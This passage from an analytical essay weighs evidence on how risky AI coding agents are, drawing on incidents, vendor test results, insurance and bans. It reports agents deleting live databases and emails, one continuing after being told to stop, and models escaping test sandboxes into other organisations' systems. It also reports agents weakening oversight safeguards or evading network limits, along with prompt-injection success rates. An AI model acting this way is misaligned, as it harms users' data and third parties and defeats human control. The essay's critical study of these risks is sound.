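His reason came from Bruce Schneier, who argues that defenders can't block every kind of prompt injection as long as language models can't tell commands from other text. Attackers can also plant text where AI companies will collect it as training data, and exploit the result years later. This argument supports withholding credentials even more strongly than it supports reviewing code, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can send a password away before anyone reviews its actions, while harmful code still has to get past a reviewer.

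Anyone can test this argument without trusting Sutter, by attacking agents as security specialists do. He also said he would change his mind if new models were designed in a way that let defenders catch up. Had he given no reason for refusing, outsiders would have had to guess whether he was worried about attacks, disliked the cost or just enjoyed writing code. Personal taste may still play a part, since he joked that he might be a "control freak".

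Sutter added that he is not an AI or security expert. His refusal shows that an experienced programmer found Schneier's argument convincing enough to act on, but because he relied on that argument, the two men's views are not independent evidence. The argument shows that attacks are possible but not how often they succeed, and the success rate may have changed since October 2025.

### Other experts' reasons

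Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer whose tests have exposed faults in many databases, distrusts AI for a different reason. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* (2026), he argues that people are bad at finding subtle errors in output that is mostly correct. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of hidden mistakes, which supports his argument. But according to Proof Editor's summary of the essays, he writes all his code by hand partly because he thinks relying on AI erodes people's skills. He could refuse even a perfectly safe agent for that reason, so his refusal is weaker evidence of danger than his argument.

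By contrast, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, wrote in "Agentic Coding Recommendations" (2025) that he ran Claude Code with all permission checks off. He acknowledged the risk and said developers could manage it by working in a container, but he found that the agent worked surprisingly well without one if he watched it a bit.

Ronacher's two reasons deserve different weight. Anyone can inspect a container and see what an agent inside it could reach, but the agent's good record so far is weak evidence about rare harm.

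### Sutter's poll

In late April 2026, Sutter wrote that he regularly heard of agents that had escaped their sandboxes, acted after people told them not to, or deleted live data. In *Poll* (2026), he asked readers to report anonymously whether an AI agent had caused harm, based on what they had seen themselves or heard directly from someone who had. He later added a snapshot of the results.

Such a poll can't provide a base rate of harm per session, whatever its result. Suppose agents do harm in one session out of 2,000, and a developer and ten colleagues each run 750 sessions a year. If they notice every harm and tell one another, there is a 98% chance that the developer can truthfully report at least one case from that year. Even if harm were ten times rarer, the chance would be 34%. All 11 people could also report the same accident.

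The voters were not a random sample either. Sutter's post listed serious failures and linked to a dramatic new one, and readers with failures of their own to report had more reason to vote.

### Three accidents to knowledgeable users

The accident Sutter linked to had just happened to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. Its founder describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). On 24 April, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It looked for another, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and its backups. The next morning, rental firms had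 customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He blames Railway for not offering tokens with narrower powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), Railway replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway recovered the data that Sunday, and deletions of this kind now take effect only after 48 hours.

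Much of the coverage repeated the agent's written "confession" that it had broken its safety rules. The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, points out that the right prompt will make a language model write a confession to almost anything, so the text is poor evidence of what went wrong. The site also argues that the PocketOS team had turned off protections that Cursor provides.

Nobody attacked PocketOS, so Sutter's argument about prompt injection doesn't explain the accident. Withholding credentials from the agent, as he does, would have prevented it, but only if that included keeping them out of files the agent could read.

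Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, had a similar accident on 26 February. He teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that lists what already exists. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026), he describes how several small decisions led to the loss:

1. He was adding a new website to the infrastructure that ran his course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but combining them saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
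2. He had left Terraform's file on his old laptop, so Terraform found nothing on its list and began to build everything again.
3. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates and fetched the old file.
4. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder, which he didn't notice, and then proposed that Terraform delete everything on its list.
5. The list now described the live platform, and Grigorev let the agent go ahead.

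In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he told Rootly that he had been running the agent with permission checks off. A permission prompt might not have prevented the loss, though, because he saw the agent's proposal and thought it made sense. Amazon, which hosted the platform, took 24 hours to restore 2.5 years of coursework from a copy he couldn't see.

Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He keeps separate backups and tests them every night. He still uses agents because they save him so much time, and he still runs his test and live systems in one cloud account because separating them would be too much work for one person. His new habits are better evidence of the risk than his old ones, since he now knows how much damage a mistake can do and which safeguard was missing, though they may also be an overreaction to one vivid event.

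The third accident happened to a safety specialist, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a whole computer, to sort her email. Tom's Hardware reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she twice told it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. Reports differ on how much she lost, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete her emails.

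Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and its success there had won her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the agent ran out of room for text, compressed what it had read so far, and lost her instruction to wait in the process. If she is right, even 1,000 clean runs on the small inbox would not have revealed this failure, because it could happen only with a large one. The agent reportedly responded by adding her rule to its permanent notes, but a written rule does not prevent it from deleting emails.

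Jason Lemkin, a software investor, also relied on instructions. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a Replit agent had wiped his database during a declared freeze on changes.

Crane and Grigorev overestimated how reliable their agents were and underestimated what the agents could destroy. In the earlier formula, a person skips a safeguard when p is below c/L, and both men put L far too low. Crane thought the token could only change web addresses, and Grigorev thought he was deleting duplicates. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Large companies make similar errors. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) cites a report that someone at Amazon Web Services set an agent's permissions wrongly, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An expert's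 relaxed settings may therefore show only that she thinks she has little to lose.

One case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and a detailed account can show which safeguard would have prevented the failure. But individual cases can't show how often failures happen. Suppose developers run 15 million sessions a week. If agents destroyed live data in one session out of 10 million, there would be one or two cases a week, enough for regular news stories. If they did so in one session out of 10,000, there would be 1,500 cases a week, and the press would probably still cover only a few.

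The famous cases are unusual because Crane, Grigorev and Yue all discovered the damage quickly and chose to publish what had happened. A company whose agent leaked a password may not know, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

### Employers that banned OpenClaw

In February 2026, Financial News reported that three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had restricted the use of OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets. In March, Chinese state-owned enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, were warned not to install it on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

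These bans are evidence about OpenClaw more than about agents in general. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's only rule "is that it has no rules". Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* notes that the two Korean companies otherwise champion AI.

The people who issue a ban also lose little by it. A security department gets the blame if an agent leaks customer records but little credit for the hours an agent saves, so it may ban a tool that would be worth the risk to the company as a whole. Employers may also ban agents to satisfy a regulator, keep data away from outside companies or steer staff towards their own products. Once a few well-known companies have banned agents, others may copy them without investigating.

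CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* is more useful than Kakao's statement because it gives a checkable reason. It explains that the agent can connect to email, read and write files, run commands and install extensions. The same objection would apply to other agents with that much access, and would be weaker for one in a sandbox.

China's policy shows that an agent can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* reports that local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered businesses subsidies of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) to build on OpenClaw, while the national government kept it out of banks and state bodies. Different authorities made these decisions, and the decisions would be consistent even if everyone agreed on how often OpenClaw fails, because a failure at a national bank could do far more harm than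 one at a start-up. Adversa, which sells AI security, nevertheless calls the government conflicted.

### Why an insurer's choice is different

An insurer's decision should be easier to interpret than an employer's or a user's. An insurer doesn't save time when a customer uses an agent, so the agent's usefulness doesn't bias its decision. It also pays for losses, including those of third parties if it sells liability cover, and it sees claims from many customers.

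In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded liabilities from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover some losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through a product developed by the start-up Armilla.

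An insurer may exclude a risk even if it doesn't think losses are likely. It may lack the data to set a price, or fear that many customers will claim at once because they use the same model. Suppose it covers the harm to other people in the earlier example, in which 1,000 developers should expect about 375 accidents a year. At $50,000 each, the claims would cost about $18.75 million. If the accidents are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than about $2 million, so the insurer can set a premium.

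If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes all 1,000 agents do the same damage on one day, the average annual cost rises by only $500,000, but in the bad year the insurer would owe an extra $50 million. The insurer might refuse to cover AI for that reason alone. An individual developer doesn't need to worry about it, because her own risk has hardly changed.

An insurance premium is more informative about the risk than an exclusion. If an insurer charged a developer $1,000 a year to cover one $50,000 loss, it could break even only if at most one such customer in 50 claimed each year, or about one claim per 37,500 sessions. The premium would reflect only harms that lead to a claim and, because insurers often require safeguards, only the risk for customers who have them.

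### Getting used to danger

Insurers can learn from other people's claims, but users and companies that rely on their own record may relax simply because nothing terrible has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Earlier flights had damaged the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people depart from a safety standard so often that the departure becomes normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book with popularising the idea.

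In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why capable engineers missed the warnings. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that engineers took them as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Everyone at NASA knew about the damage, and following the official review procedure made people more confident, though the reviewers depended on the project teams for their information. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia following a similar history of foam damage. So open agreement among well-informed experts can be weak evidence of safety if it rests mainly on past luck.

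Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has demonstrated many prompt injection attacks, applied the idea to AI in December 2025 in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies relax human oversight because "it worked last time", and that temporary shortcuts then become normal and people forget why the safeguards existed. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until an attack does serious economic harm.

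The comparison is weakened by the fact that agents have improved a great deal, while NASA's O-rings did not get better with each flight. Anthropic's developers may be responding sensibly to a better model when they give it access they would have refused a year earlier. Rehberger's explanation would be more convincing if a company had relaxed its rules without new test results, a better model or a tighter sandbox.

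In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this process with experiments on near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure. Students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

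In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who had read about near misses felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If developers react the same way, asking them for the odds of an accident won't reveal that they have become bolder.

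*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and fewer when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Crane and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they hadn't known existed, so their accidents were partly near misses. Grigorev treated his as a failure and rebuilt his safeguards. A developer who instead counted such a session as clean because it did no lasting harm would underestimate her risk. With 750 clean sessions, the highest plausible rate of harm is about 1 in 250. If she counts one of those sessions as a failure because it was a near miss, that rate rises to about 1 in 158.

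## What vendors claim and how far it can be checked

Vendors have records of far more accidents and near misses than any one developer, but their damaging admissions deserve more weight than their slogans. A false slogan does a vendor little harm, whereas admitting that its agent broke into another organisation's computers hurts it even if the admission is true.

### Slogans and warnings

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that layering several defences cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks to "~0". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quoted him with enthusiasm, and The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved the problem for web browsers. No attack succeeded in one of Anthropic's tests, but that test used a browser with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while Cherny had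 mentioned auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's published coding tests for Opus 5 didn't include auto mode.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make the broader claim that AI models can already do more than people ask of them. An outsider would need to know which tasks they mean and what happens when a model fails to check this claim.

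Vendors' documentation is more cautious. OpenAI warns Codex users that network access exposes the agent to prompt injection, and Anthropic says auto mode can't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. General warnings are weak evidence of danger because a vendor has legal reasons to publish them even if its agent is fairly safe.

Warnings are more useful when they include a measured error rate. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that miss rate, the expected loss in the earlier example of an unconfined laptop would fall from $120 a session to about $20, compared with $12 for someone who read every prompt carefully.

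The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

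### What the prompt injection tests measured

AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes these results for attacks on agents that reason before acting:

| Work the agent was doing | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
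| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

The added safeguard in the first two tests was a probe that checks incoming text for hidden instructions. The browsing test used auto mode, which combines such probes with the classifier.

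Anthropic could accurately say that 0.56% of attacks in the coding test succeeded, or that a third of the scenarios had at least one successful attack. In the computer test without safeguards, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The 0.54% average therefore greatly understates the risk to someone in that situation.

Finding no successful attack in 129 browsing scenarios doesn't show that the problem is solved. By the rule of three, it is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. An earlier result of zero was also followed by a worse one. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had failed in a coding test. In the coding test on the Opus 5 card, 7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, probably because the attacks had improved more than the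 model.

Progress has still been fast. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, which would be 11 of 14. If the two tests are comparable, attackers succeeded in one scenario with Opus 5.

The tests were harder than real life in some ways, since the attackers could practise on the same scenarios and try again without anyone catching them. In the coding test, though, they had practised on earlier models rather than Opus 5. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can create false confidence, and it was still setting up a public contest to attack Opus 5 when it published the card.

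The card also compares Anthropic's model with OpenAI's. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic didn't write the benchmark, which government institutes in Britain and the United States helped build. Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards, while rival models may have had some. But both companies have since released newer models, and the comparison doesn't cover the sandbox that confines Codex by default.

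### Admissions against interest

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems during security tests.

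Such admissions are believable because they hurt the vendors that make them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) links to a report that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. Vendors may also admit to something because they expect others to reveal it.

A vendor's alarming statements can still serve its interests. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He may well be sincere, but rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and a warning about how powerful AI has become can serve as an advertisement. A specific increase in a vendor's own risk rating is harder to explain by self-interest. In September, Anthropic's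 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

A vendor can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

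The model probably had no way to reach a real company in most of the 481 million transcripts, so the four incidents do not imply a risk of one in 120 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and no cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Neither figure estimates the risk to a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug.

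### What vendors know and what they publish

If an agent causes harm in one session out of 2,000, a vendor with a million sessions has about 500 cases to learn from. It can compare models and settings, and may notice within days that an update has made harm more common. It can't recognise every harm, though. A log of an upload doesn't show whether the file was confidential, and a thief may use a stolen password on a system the vendor never sees.

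The vendor can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a safe agent has a 90% chance of passing any given test and a risky one has a 30% chance. If the vendor names one test in advance and the agent passes, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an outsider who began 50% confident that the agent is safe should become 75% confident. If the vendor instead runs five independent tests and publishes one that the agent passed, the ratio falls to 1.2, because a risky agent has an 83% chance of passing at least one. The outsider's confidence should then rise only to 55%, even though the published result is true.

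Anthropic publishes some unflattering results. The Opus 5 card shows that a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, resisted attacks better in coding and browsing when neither had added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests. Outsiders still depend on what Anthropic lets them see. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

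Most agent developers disclose far less. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, seven specialists examined public information about 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine of the 30 had published capability scores.

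University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". The index it describes can't show how dangerous the agents are, because a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, since a seller with good results would publish them. But this works only if buyers know that the seller has results. When 25 of 30 agents have no published results, buyers can learn little from silence about which agents are risky.

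In medicine, studies paid for by a product's seller report positive outcomes more often than other studies. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed industry sponsorship of drug and device studies in 2012 and 2017. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that in the 2012 review, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independently funded studies were positive, about 66 of 100 sponsored ones would be. The 2017 review combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

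The sponsored studies in the 2012 review didn't score worse on standard measures of bias, so those measures can't explain the difference. Companies may have compared their own treatments with weak ones, or drawn conclusions their data didn't justify. They may also have paid only for trials of products that were likely to work, in which case many of the positive results would be correct.

Publishing the methods doesn't seem to solve the problem. A protocol describes how researchers ran a trial, but not why the company chose that trial over another. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Full protocols were available for 359 of the 409, and those trials favoured the sponsor at least as often as the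 rest.

Nobody has measured the equivalent effect for AI agents. The medical evidence suggests discounting a vendor's results without ignoring them, and trusting them more when someone else chose the test.

### Companies that gain from alarm

Security companies have the opposite incentive. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of security professionals were concerned about how AI agents at work would affect security. It also advises companies to monitor agents and learn what normal behaviour looks like in their own organisation, and Darktrace sells software that does this.

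The 92% may be accurate, but "concerned" could mean anything from mild unease to a refusal to use agents, and being concerned is part of a security professional's job. If 95% would say they were concerned about risky agents and 85% about safe ones, a "concerned" answer is weak evidence of risk, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Darktrace also found that 37% of security leaders worked at organisations with a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than the year before. That figure measures what organisations had done, but not whether those without a policy were unconcerned or just slow to adopt one.

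PromptArmor, another security company, advertises that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor wants a high attack success rate and Anthropic wants a low one, but both can be honest because they use different attacks and tasks. A buyer should look for the test that most resembles her own work and be wary of averaging the two rates.

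### The deployment overhang

In its study of how much autonomy people give agents, Anthropic argued that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns lasted only about 42 minutes. Turns had also lengthened steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which could be because users were slow to discover what a model could do.

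The first comparison is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent ran, so an agent that does five hours of human work in 42 minutes has no overhang. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, so they measured how often a model succeeds but not how much harm its failures would do.

Suppose an unsupervised agent succeeds at half of its tasks. Each success saves the user $200 and each failure wastes $20, so the user gains an average of $90 per task. If the agent also has a 1% chance per task of destroying data worth $60,000, the user loses an average of $510 per task. In a sandbox where the same accident costs $100, the user gains an average of $89. The success rate is 50% in all three cases, but refusing to let the agent work alone would be wise only in the second.

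Short turns could therefore mean that developers underestimate their agents, that the agents can reach something valuable, or that nobody wants to review five hours of changes at once. Anthropic's staff got better results while intervening less, which is some evidence for an overhang, but they worked with a vendor's safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also earn more when agents do more work, which doesn't make the claim false but is a reason to want better evidence.

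An experiment could settle much of this. A vendor could randomly select some willing users, give their agents more autonomy, and compare them with the other willing users on similar work, measuring how much each group finished and what losses users and other people suffered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1 in 2,000 sessions to 1 in 1,000, the vendor would need about 47,000 sessions in each group. One developer would need more than 60 years to produce that many, but a large vendor could collect them within days. It would then have to wait months for leaks to be discovered, and would need to report results separately for agents with and without a sandbox. If the group with more autonomy finished more work and suffered no more harm, that would show that users had been more cautious than they needed to be.

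### Vendors' own staff

Anthropic, which builds AI agents, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 for "How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic". They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate only 0 to 20% of it.

That share has probably grown. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But according to The Rundown AI, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Neither figure measures how often staff let an agent work unsupervised.

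OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers hand over. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, the company estimated how often agents finished without human help:

| Work given to agents | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
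| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to October) |

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. In March, agents succeeded at 23 out of every 100 shorter tasks. If researchers had then learned not to delegate 50 of the 77 that failed, the success rate would have doubled to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Better models surely explain part of the rise, but the figures can't show how much.

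These researchers also delegate tasks that they expect agents to fail much of the time. This makes sense when a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to spot, so an expert can use an agent all day without considering it reliable. Some of the researchers complained of "AI slop", yet when 101 people were asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

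Staff incentives weaken the evidence further. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and their employer covers the cost. Staff may also own shares, work beside the people who built the product and copy one another's habits. Inside knowledge varies too, because someone who trains models may never read the incident log.

Vendors' safeguards matter even more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring, sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and code reviews among the protections on internal use. Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions while staff were using it, and an early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. A customer without such monitoring might never have known. If these safeguards stop nine in 10 harmful actions, an agent that poses a risk of 1 in 20,000 to an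 Anthropic employee would pose a risk of 1 in 2,000 to a customer who uses it without them.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

The limits vendors keep on their own staff are therefore better evidence than the staff's enthusiasm. OpenAI would save trouble and look more confident if it let its engineers run Codex without a sandbox or with open-ended network access. It allows neither, which suggests well-informed people there think the restrictions are worth the trouble.

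### Who knows more about each kind of failure

Vendors and practitioners have different blind spots, so whom to believe depends on the failure in question.

| Failure | Who is better informed | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | The practitioner, on her own projects | Vendors advertise successes, and users may overestimate the time saved |
| Destructive actions | The vendor on how often they happen, the practitioner on what she could lose | Vendors may blame users, and users may trust backups they haven't tested |
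| Data leaks | The vendor, though it misses many | Vendors have reasons to keep quiet, and users take a lack of visible trouble for safety |
| Prompt injection | Vendors and outside testers | Vendors prefer low success rates, security companies prefer high ones, and users rarely notice attacks |

Vendors and practitioners largely agree about the risk of faulty work. OpenAI's own figures show agents failing at more than half of the longer tasks, and nearly half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI only when they could easily verify its output. An outsider can be fairly confident that someone still needs to check agents' work on difficult tasks.

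Anthropic and Grigorev are also both cautious about letting agents take destructive actions on live systems. Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode alone for high-stakes infrastructure, although it would gain from saying the opposite. Grigorev now runs destructive commands himself, even though leaving them to an agent would save him time.

Users and vendors both dislike permission prompts, but their incentives make this agreement weaker evidence against the prompts. Users want fewer interruptions and vendors want agents to get more done, so both would want to drop the prompts even if they prevented some harm.

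Vendors disclose little about leaks, and practitioners' habits reveal almost nothing more. The best evidence is what practitioners and vendors restrict. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and OpenAI blocks network access for Codex's commands by default.

The gap between claims and evidence is widest for prompt injection. Most developers can't tell whether their agent would resist an attack, so their confidence should carry little weight against a published test. Vendors' tests show large improvements, but vendors claim less in their careful statements than in their slogans. Anthropic describes every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route for an attack, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Sutter keeps his credentials away from agents for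 much the same reason.
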